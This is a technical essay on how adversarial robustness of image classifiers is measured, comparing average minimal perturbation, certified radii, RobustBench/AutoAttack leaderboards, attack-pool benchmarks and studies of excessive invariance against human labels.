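The constant classifier is equally a problem for averages based on attacks. No change to the input alters its answer, so its distance to the boundary is infinite on every input it gets right, as is its average minimal perturbation. An attack would never succeed on those inputs, and the Holistic AI function that averages only over successes would return zero. If the classifier's logits are constant too, its input gradient is zero everywhere and its loss sensitivity is 0, the best possible score. Both measures therefore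 need to be reported with ordinary accuracy, preferably for each class. The median distance is less vulnerable to this problem, since it is zero whenever the classifier misclassifies more than half of the inputs.

Easy inputs can also dominate an attack-based average, but less sharply, because the steep $\Phi^{-1}$ curve comes from smoothing. With attacks, each unit of distance counts the same wherever the classifier gains it, but a gain from 2 to 3 on one input still cancels a fall from 0.1 to 0 on ten others. In Carlini and colleagues' exact measurements, the average rose even though the distance fell for some inputs.

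The ceiling set by the number of samples has no counterpart in an attack without a size limit. More samples tend to raise a certified radius towards the value the formula would give for the exact $p$, whereas more attack steps can only lower the smallest distance found so far. The certified average also depends on the statistics used to compute it. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, study a version of the formula that includes the runner-up class's probability, $p_2$:

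$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

If the leading class has a probability of 0.45 and no other exceeds 0.10, the simpler formula gives no certified radius, while this one gives 0.58σ. But it requires confidence limits for several classes at once, which loosens each one. Delattre and colleagues reduce this effect by grouping the unlikely classes together. Such an improvement can raise the average certified radius without any change to the network.

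### Practice since the critique

Researchers still use average certified radius, although no rebuttal of Sun and colleagues' paper seems to have appeared. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports it as a sign of overall robustness, alongside certified accuracy at different radii. The paper describes the average as covering correctly classified test points. If it excludes misclassified points, it has the same weakness as attack-based averages that exclude them. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) divides the average by the noise level. This prevents a model from scoring higher merely because it uses more noise, but the result no longer shows the absolute size of the perturbations the model withstands.

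*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports certified accuracy at separate radii, but one of its options for choosing each method's noise level is to maximise the area under the certified accuracy curve. For a classifier, this area is the average certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy at six L1 radii from 0.5 to 3.0. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives the average loss in certified accuracy when an evaluator uses fewer samples.

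The median certified radius has the same ceiling as the mean. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 noisy copies per input and reported median radii of 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for one detector at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Each median is 1.826 times the noise level, the largest radius that 200 identical answers can certify at 99.9% confidence. A detector that always named one class would have the same medians if that class made up most of the test set. The reported certified accuracy of 100%, rather than the medians, shows that this detector's answers were correct.

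## Thirty defended models compared at every perturbation size

Most researchers who compare defended image classifiers report robust accuracy at one chosen perturbation size, rather than an average distance or an average radius. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for such comparisons because evaluation errors often made defences look more robust than they were.

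Testing at a fixed perturbation size gives the failure rate under a specified threat, which an average distance does not. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top model has a robust accuracy of 73.71% against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. An attacker with that limit can get at least 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified, including 632 that the model gets wrong without any attack.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

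RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss and the other uses a ratio of logit differences. The third attack is FAB, and the fourth is Square, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The project documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' index entry *robustbench* includes a demonstration that runs only the two APGD attacks on 50 images. The classifier labeled 46 correctly before the attack. The cross-entropy version made it misclassify 19 of those, and the other version one of the remaining 27, which left a robust accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58%.

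AutoAttack can miss harmful changes, so RobustBench also lists the best known robust accuracy, which takes other evaluations into account, and ranks models by it.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, largest network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The Neural ODE's figure fell when evaluators added adversarial images made for the model it was based on, which matches one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. MeanSparse ranks first by AutoAttack's figures but second by the best known ones. Bunzel (2026) uses the AutoAttack column in *VanillaBench* and so names MeanSparse the most robust model. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, another MeanSparse model drops from 44.78% to 42.25% and also loses first place.

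RobustBench accepts only defences whose input gradients are generally non-zero and whose classifiers contain no randomness or optimisation loop. These conditions rule out many of the designs that Athalye and colleagues broke and make a standard attack more reliable on the remaining defences.

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the newest from 2024. As of August 2025, the project's code had last been changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. The top entry may therefore not be the most robust model in existence.

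Rony and colleagues reported 67.6% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network at an L2 size of 0.5, which is close to the leaderboard's figure of 66.44%. Four other defences on the leaderboard, listed with papers from 2019 and 2020, keep less than 2% robust accuracy at the L-infinity size of 8/255.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors spot nearly all of AutoAttack's altered images at that size. The objection is partly valid for a system that includes a detector, although AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors and a real attacker might. If smaller changes matter more in practice, the ranking at 8/255 may be the wrong one to use.

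Some models on the leaderboard rank differently depending on the perturbation size. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, correctly classifies 95.19% of unaltered images, compared with 93.68% for the top model. At 8/255, its accuracy is 69.71%, compared with 73.71% for the top model. Their robustness curves must cross between 0 and 8/255, and a company that expects few attacks might reasonably prefer MixedNUTS. Bunzel estimates that the CIFAR-10 models on this leaderboard are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

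### An average that prefers the more fragile model

Averages have the opposite problem. Suppose every test input of model A lies at distance 1.0 from the decision boundary, while half of model B's inputs lie at 0.1 and half at 2.5.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimal perturbation | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
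| Robust accuracy at 1.5 | 0% | 50% |

B has the larger average, but an attacker limited to changes of 0.5 can fool it on half of its inputs and can never fool A. Against an attacker limited to changes of 1.5, B is clearly better. Moving B's distant inputs from 2.5 to 5 would nearly double its average, to 2.55, without protecting any more inputs against either attacker.

The whole curve shows all of this, but drawing it requires an estimate of the minimal distance for every input, which a fixed-size evaluation does not provide.

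### AttackBench and the smallest change found by any attack

The quality of those estimates depends on both the attack and its implementation. *AttackBench* measured both effects by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of these implementations on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Many implementations return the last altered image they tried, so the benchmark recorded the best one found during the search.

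For each image, the benchmark keeps the smallest harmful change that any of the attacks found. These distances give the lowest robustness curve that the attacks can jointly produce, and the benchmark scores each attack by how close its own curve comes:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the classifier's ordinary accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the perturbation size at which the joint curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the joint curve up to that size. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best distance on every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon_0$ for any image the classifier gets right.

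For the four earlier inputs at distances 0, 1, 2 and 5, $\rho(0)$ is 0.75, $\varepsilon_0$ is 5 and $A^*$ is 2. An attack that finds a distance of 3 instead of 2 for the third input, and is otherwise perfect, has an area of 2.25. Its optimality is (3.75 − 2.25) / (3.75 − 2), or 86%.

No attack averaged 100% across the networks. On CIFAR-10, the best averages were 98.4% in L0, 93.2% in L1, 92.9% in L2 and 97.6% in L-infinity.

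Differences between libraries were much larger. In L1, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. By default, the toolbox starts the attack from five random points instead of one, and it uses up its passes before trying smaller changes. On ImageNet in L2, the original code scored 36.2% and another library's version scored 95.9%, apparently because that version uses a different loss by default. A paper that reports using APGD without naming the implementation therefore omits important information.

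The toolbox's DeepFool also did badly in L2 on CIFAR-10, succeeding on 84.9% of images with an optimality of 32.3%. Averaging only over successful attacks, as the empirical robustness function does, would omit about 15% of the images and overstate the minimal distance for many of the others.

### Scionis and colleagues' thirty defences

Scionis and colleagues used the same idea to compare defences instead of attacks. They estimated robustness curves in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity for 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and ten defended ImageNet models, mostly from RobustBench, on 1,000 images. Twenty-two of the models were trained against L-infinity changes, which is the usual choice. Four were trained against L2, two against L0, one against L1, and one against L1, L2 and L-infinity together.

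The attack pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a new version of APGD that searches directly for the smallest change. Scionis and colleagues also ran the attacks towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and ran most of the attacks from five random starting points. They use the term "attack frontier" for the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image.

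Running the entire pool on every new model would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller sets of attacks. Their procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack that raises average optimality most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. It records the set at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the sets using 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13, where average optimality stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its value on the first 17. DDN had been the best single L2 attack in *AttackBench* but is in none of the L2 sets, presumably because the other attacks already found changes as small.

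The table compares the 12,000-query sets with AutoAttack on the 13 test defences. The standard perturbation sizes for L1, L2 and L-infinity are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Norm | At least as strong as AutoAttack over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard size | Average robust accuracy at the standard size, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
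| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The new sets are a clear improvement in L2. In L-infinity, the norm of the main leaderboards, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the perturbation size it was given, and it also uses fewer queries. It stops attacking an image once it has fooled the classifier, and it needed at most 6,691 queries per image on average for any of these 13 models. But those queries give only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

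The whole-curve column is a little less certain than the others. AutoAttack doesn't return minimal distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes per model and joined the points with straight lines. This can make the area under its curve slightly too large or too small.

The biggest correction among the 13 is for a network from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' work on gradient penalties. At an L2 size of 3, its robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. At an L-infinity size of 4/255, the size used in its training penalty, the two evaluations differ by only 0.2 points. A defence's score can therefore be reliable for one norm and inflated for another.

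All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so masked gradients could make them all fail at once. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients. Optimality is also measured against the best result in the pool, so an attack with 99% optimality may still find perturbations well above the true minimum.

### Rankings that change with the size of the attack

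Scionis and colleagues next ranked the defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. For L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking over the range of sizes. For L-infinity perturbations on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

Some of these changes in rank reflect only small differences in accuracy. At an L2 size of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 defences have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a model just below them could pass all five by gaining two points. With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a few of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

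Other changes are too large for that explanation. The table uses figures from the 12,000-query sets to show two pairs of models whose curves cross beyond the standard perturbation size. The last column gives Scionis and colleagues' Defense Optimality Index, a score for the whole curve.

| Images, norm and standard size | Model | Robust accuracy at the standard size | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | trained against L-infinity | 70.3% | 59.5% |
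| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | trained against three norms | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | gradient penalty | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | adversarial training on filtered data | 45.3% | 74.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained against three norms trails by more than 11 points at perturbation size 0.5 but is slightly ahead on the index, because it is more robust to larger perturbations. On ImageNet, a lead of almost nine points at the standard size shrinks to less than one on the index. This fits the earlier evidence that the gradient penalty works best close to the unaltered image.

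The figures reported by Scionis and colleagues point to at least two L-infinity crossings of this kind, though they describe the ImageNet pair as the only one they observed. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest L-infinity index, 87.7%, has a robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255. Another model has a lower index, 83.8%, but a higher robust accuracy, 67.9%, and, according to the leaderboard, a higher ordinary accuracy. The first model's curve must therefore be higher at some other perturbation size, almost certainly above 8/255.

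Changing the norm reorders the models even more. The table gives the index for five CIFAR-10 defences.

| Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| L1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| L2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| L-infinity | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% |

The models in the first four rows each came first in their own norm. The L-infinity winner ranks 16th of 20 in L2. At the standard L1 perturbation size of 12, its accuracy is 7.8%, compared with 51.7% for the model trained against L1. A good L-infinity score is therefore poor evidence of robustness to an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot. The pattern is weaker on ImageNet, where one model came first in three norms and third in L-infinity.

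### Why the index is an average minimal perturbation

To compute the index, Scionis and colleagues imagine an ideal model that does as well on each image as the best defence for that image in the group. The index is the area under a defence's robustness curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve, with both areas measured up to the size at which the ideal model's curve reaches zero. No defence has a larger distance than the ideal model on any image, so every defence's curve has also reached zero by that size, and the areas include the whole of both curves.

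The area under a complete robustness curve equals the average minimal perturbation, as shown earlier. If $d_f(x_i)$ is the distance the attacks found for defence $f$ on image $x_i$, with zero for a misclassified image, the index is therefore

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_f(x_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{g}\, d_g(x_i)}$$

where $g$ runs over all the defences in the group. The denominator is the same for every defence, so ranking by the index is exactly the same as ranking by the average minimal perturbation.

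In the earlier example, the ideal model has a distance of 1.0 on the inputs where B is weak and 2.5 on the rest, for an average of 1.75. Model A's index is 1.0/1.75, or 57%, and B's is 1.3/1.75, or 74%. B scores higher on the index, as it does on the average, and neither measure shows B's weakness at 0.1.

The division makes the scores depend on which models are in the group. Adding a third model with a distance of 5 on every input would lower A's index to 20% and B's to 26%, but their order would stay the same. Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed group so that others can compare new defences on a common scale.

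A classifier that always gives the same answer would make the index useless, because its infinite distances would raise the ideal model's average to infinity and reduce every ordinary defence's index to zero. An evaluator would have to exclude such a model or cap the distances.

### What a single ranking gains and loses

Ranking by the average avoids the need to justify a perturbation limit such as 8/255, and a developer can't improve the score just by moving many images from slightly inside a known limit to slightly outside it. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the ranking was also identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, so 4,000 queries were usually enough to rank the models.

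However, the score no longer describes any particular attacker, so a reader cannot tell from an index of 60% how many images an attacker with a given limit could exploit. Scionis and colleagues partly acknowledge this, advising anyone choosing between two defences to consider which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

The full curves can also let a developer reject a new model early, which a single number can't justify. Suppose a developer has tested an existing model with 12,000 queries per image and a new one with 4,000. If the new model's curve is lower at every perturbation size, the developer can reject it without further testing, because more queries can only lower its curve. One of the L-infinity comparisons on CIFAR-10 ended this way after a third of the queries. This assumes that the existing model's curve is accurate. If masked gradients had raised that curve, the developer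 could reject the better model.

### Other ways to summarise robustness

Expected viable performance also averages over perturbation sizes, but it counts any accuracy below a chosen minimum as zero. Suppose all sizes from 0 to 2.5 are equally likely and the minimum is 60% accuracy. Model A is viable up to size 1.0 and scores 0.40, while Model B is viable only up to 0.1 and scores 0.04. Lowering the minimum to 40% leaves A at 0.40 and raises B to 0.52. It is helpful that users must decide what counts as a working system, but their decision can reverse the ranking.

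Adversarial hypervolume is the area under a curve of the lowest confidence an attacker can force at each perturbation size, so it reflects how far an attack lowers the classifier's confidence as well as whether the prediction changes. It can separate two models that have equal distances but lose confidence at different rates. It can also reintroduce the rescaling problem. For the linear classifier with score $3x_1 + 4x_2$ at the input (2, 1), the area is 1.72 if confidence is defined as the correct class's probability minus the other's. Dividing the weights by ten cuts the area to 0.48, although the decision boundary is still at distance 2.

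Adversarial sparsity measures how rare harmful changes are at a given size. In its L2 form, it is the average angle that an attacker starting in a random direction has to turn to reach a harmful one. In the same linear example, with changes of length 2.5, the harmful directions span 74 degrees and the average turn is 57 degrees. If the wrong class instead occupied a spike that came equally close to the input but spanned only 10 degrees, the average turn would be 85 degrees and the minimal distance would still be 2. The spike is harder to find by chance, but its narrowness offers little protection from an attacker whose gradients point straight to it.

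## Image classifiers that ignore changes they should notice

Every ranking so far has treated a larger distance to the decision boundary as better, which makes sense only if the change to the image doesn't alter the correct answer. If someone adds a few strokes to a 3 until people read it as an 8, a classifier that still answers 3 is wrong. Yet its distance to the boundary is larger than that of a classifier that responds to the strokes, and its loss may also be flatter in that direction. Both measures can therefore rate the mistaken classifier as more robust. The extreme case is the constant classifier, which gives every image the same answer.

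*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this failure excessive invariance. It shows that one can alter the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations, the values it computes on the way to its answer. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), examines whether training for robustness makes the final answers too invariant as well. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) is a longer version of the same study.

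### Turning one digit into another

An ordinary attack makes a small change that alters the classifier's answer but not the correct one. The opposite attack needs a small change that alters the correct answer, and no gradient leads to it because people decide what the correct answer is. To alter an MNIST 8, the program instead takes the training images of every other digit, rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them slightly, and picks the result, perhaps a 3, that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.

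Not all of the differences matter, so the program groups the pixels that differ into clusters and tries each combination of clusters. A generative model trained to produce realistic digits scores how plausible each candidate looks, so a person doesn't have to inspect them all. This step halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differed from the originals in 26 pixels on average. For L-infinity, the program instead moves every pixel's value at most 0.3 or 0.4 towards its value in the chosen target image.

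Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit. The method succeeded on 55 of 100 images in L0, 21 at an L-infinity size of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. At 0.4, 88% of these handmade images changed class, so the automated search misses many changes that a person can find. All the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so the labels were reliable.

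### How often the classifiers matched people

Tramèr and colleagues tested six classifiers on the images that had changed class. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new human labels, alongside its ordinary robust accuracy. ABS is a defence that classifies a digit by how well a generative model of each class can reproduce it. Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white.

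| Classifier | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement, L-infinity 0.4 | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% | 0% | 80% |
| Sparse defence for L0 | 8% | 19% | 27% | 45% | 38% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% | 63% | 47% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 92% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 56% |
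| Adversarial training, L2 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 40% | 27% |

The two classifiers with the best robust accuracy at 0.3 gave the same label as people on none of the images altered by that amount. The pattern is weaker in L0, where Binary-ABS is the most robust but matched people more often than two less robust models did. The samples are also small. Only about 21 images changed class at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% agreement is about seven images.

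I would worry more about the baseline. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network matched people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L-infinity ones. The L0 figures for the five defended models were the same as in 2020, so two of the five did slightly better in L0 than the undefended network. How much harm a defence appears to do therefore depends a good deal on which undefended network it is compared with.

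A second experiment avoids most of this problem by varying only the size of the changes used in adversarial training. Agreement with people fell as that size grew, and it was below the undefended network's even for training sizes under 0.1. The network trained at 0.2 had 6% accuracy under ordinary attack at 0.3, so its protection hardly extended past the training size. It still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on the altered images at 0.3 and 0.4.

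Certified models can also ignore changes they should notice. One was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that size, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and the human labels 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its agreement with the human labels was 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and changes of this size sometimes alter the correct answer.

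### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

A classifier can ignore meaningful strokes and still do well on ordinary test digits. One example is a simple defence, discussed by Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019, that rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 before classifying the image. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely reduces accuracy, and an L-infinity change has to approach 0.5 before it flips many of them. But rounding also erases a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.49, even if that stroke turns a 1 into a 4 for any human reader.

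Tramèr and colleagues explain the general case with an artificial dataset. The correct class depends only on the sign of one input value, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second value, always 1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the class in the wider world, but it nearly always has the same sign as the first in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. The minimal L-infinity perturbation is 0.5 on every input for a classifier that uses the first value, and 1 for a classifier that uses the second. The second classifier therefore has twice the average minimal perturbation, and almost perfect test accuracy, even though it uses the wrong value.

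They suspect that MNIST contains such shortcuts because its digits are centred and straightened. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an image is an 8, and small changes barely affect the prediction, but people don't recognise an 8 that way. Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training should make the shortcuts less useful. This raised the networks' agreement with people, but networks trained this way against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

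### Two points that no radius can satisfy

Tramèr and colleagues argue that choosing a smaller radius would not fix the problem seen in these experiments, because no radius around an input prevents both kinds of error unless distance in the chosen norm matches the true differences between classes.

Suppose an input has two values, and the correct class is positive whenever the first value is above zero. From the input (0.5, 0), the point (−0.1, 0) is 0.6 away and belongs to the negative class, while (0.5, 2) is 2 away and still belongs to the positive class. Requiring a classifier to keep its answer within a fixed radius of the input can't rule out mistakes at both points, because a radius of 0.6 or more forces it to get the near point wrong, and a radius below 2 allows it to get the far point wrong.

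A distance that ignored the second value would help with these two points, but choosing it requires knowing what determines the class. The paper calls a distance aligned if, from any input, every point of the same class is closer than every point of a different class. With an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, a classifier could label every input correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem perfectly.

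The argument does not show that robustness within a small radius is harmful. If the radius is smaller than the distance from every test input to the nearest point of another class, a perfect classifier is robust within it, so requiring this robustness does not force any mistakes. The drop in agreement at small training sizes was observed in networks trained on MNIST and does not follow from the argument.

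*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) proves a related result about all possible inputs rather than a test set. If inputs can vary continuously, no classifier that gives more than one answer can keep its answer constant within a fixed radius of every input, however small the radius. This is because the answer has to switch somewhere on a line between two inputs with different answers, and points on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. Robustness at every input would also be undesirable, since a correct classifier has to switch its answer where the classes meet.

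### The reply that this happens only with large changes to simple images

An L-infinity change of 0.4 is very large, and MNIST digits are made of a few strokes. The usual limits for photographs are much smaller, and a defender of the standard measures can argue that changes within those limits would never turn a dog into a cat. Tramèr and colleagues concede part of this. They chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes. Their ImageNet examples far exceed the standard L2 limit of 3. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of size 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry is a change of size 22.

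Much better evidence comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered ImageNet photographs by following the gradients of several networks, then showed the results to 119 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Changes guided by an ordinary network had almost no effect on the answers. With a network adversarially trained at an L2 size of 3, changes of size 30 made about 90% of the answers differ from the original category. When they targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

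So people's answers do change at sizes that look small compared with the distance between photographs, but a change of size 30 is still ten times the standard limit. Gaziv and colleagues also found that the change typically had to be about twice as large for people's answers to shift as often as those of a network of the same robust type. Such a network is therefore still too sensitive in these directions, and a larger minimal perturbation would bring it closer to human judgement. The reply mostly holds for L2 changes on ImageNet.

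It does less well on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) introduced the model that leads the RobustBench list. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images the model got wrong at the standard L-infinity size of 8/255. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters named the correct class, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In about 280 of these (39%), the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attacked image showed a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

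The study had only four raters, and they knew its purpose. Some of the 727 images may also have been hard to recognise before the attack, since the model misclassified some test images even without one. Still, each rater's accuracy fell by at least 21% between the original and the attacked images, so the attack caused much of the difficulty. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

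Unlike with the altered digits, the classifier changed its answer along with people on these images, and the benchmark marked it wrong. To get those 280 images marked correct, a developer would have to make the model keep answering "dog" when people see a cat. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* also fitted a curve to many training runs, which suggests that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited training. People would score about the same, 90.46%, assuming they would correctly label all the attacked images the model got right.

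*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers informal support. A lecture audience saw attacked images within the same 8/255 limit and chose from a short list of classes. Like the model, they mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two examples shown to a lecture audience are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show that staying within the limit does not guarantee that the original label remains correct.

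### Answers that survive after the image is gone

A classifier with a small minimal perturbation can still be excessively invariant, because its answer may stay the same much farther from the input in other directions.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, exploited this with a reversed attack on CIFAR-10 networks. Each step lowers the loss for the correct class while keeping the image at least a chosen L2 distance from the original. An undefended network kept its answer on all the images with almost full confidence, even at distance 16. Carlini and Wagner had needed an average change of only 0.17 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Five people who labelled a sample of Borji's images were 85% accurate on the originals, 63% at distance 5 and 8% at distance 16, where they mostly chose "cannot tell". An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy also kept all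 of its answers.

Even with only five raters, a fall from 85% to 8% is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that the networks were wrong, because the images had become unreadable rather than turning into another class. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such images from their definition because they have no correct label. Still, a good classifier would at least have become less confident. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports a similar result for single output units of an adversarially trained ImageNet network. It found images that left a unit's response intact at an average L2 distance of 271 from a reference image, about twice the typical distance between two photographs.

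### A limit for each input

A fixed radius can be too large for some inputs and too small for others, so each input could have its own. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) notes that a radius small enough for inputs near another class gives inputs far from any other class less protection than they could easily have. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes adaptive robustness, which requires a classifier to keep its answer around an input only as far as an ideal classifier would. Because the ideal classifier is unknown, adaptive robustness cannot be computed directly from data, so the paper offers a substitute that can be estimated. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) instead measures how quickly the distance to the decision boundary grows from the edge of a class towards its centre, so that difficult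 inputs are not expected to be far from the boundary.

The same idea limits how large the average minimal perturbation should be. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to input $x$ that would make people assign it to a different class. If a classifier's distance $\Delta(x)$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier still predicts the old class at a point where that class is wrong. A classifier that avoids this error on every input therefore has an average no larger than the mean of $\varepsilon^*(x)$.

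Suppose inputs are single numbers, the correct class changes at 0, and the test inputs are 0.5, 3 and −5. The limits are the distances from these inputs to 0, which are 0.5, 3 and 5, with a mean of 2.83. A classifier that switches class at −2 gets all three inputs right, and its distances are 2.5, 5 and 3. Their mean of 3.5 is higher than the perfect classifier's, although this classifier mislabels everything between −2 and 0. Each distance has to be compared with its own limit, because an average can hide excessive invariance. For example, a classifier that switches at 0.4 has distances of 0.1, 2.6 and 5.4. Their mean of 2.7 is below the mean limit, but the classifier is too invariant at −5, where its distance of 5.4 exceeds the limit of 5.

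For real images, estimating $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest edit that changes the true class, requires human judgment. Each altered image that people assign to a new class gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon^*(x)$, because the smallest class-changing edit can be no larger. If a classifier's certified radius at that input exceeds the bound, the classifier is provably wrong there. The search took minutes per digit, and people sometimes disagree on labels, but even rough bounds are useful. On 55 of 100 MNIST digits, edits averaging 26 pixels were enough to change the class. The original evaluation of defensive distillation reported an average minimal perturbation of 108 pixels. If that figure had been correct, the network would almost certainly have been ignoring changes that turn one digit into another.

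## What the measures predict about noise, blur and new test sets

Sensor noise, poor focus and fog usually leave the correct answer unchanged, so they should not change the classifier's answer either. The average minimal perturbation depends on the worst direction around each input, so it may not predict robustness to changes like these, which nobody chose to fool the classifier. For random noise and a flat decision boundary, however, the minimal perturbation and robustness to noise are exactly related.

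### Random noise and a flat boundary

Suppose an input lies at distance $r$ from a flat boundary, and a sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the input across. However many input values there are, that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation $s$, and the classifier errs when it exceeds $r$. The error rate is therefore

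$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(-r/s)$$

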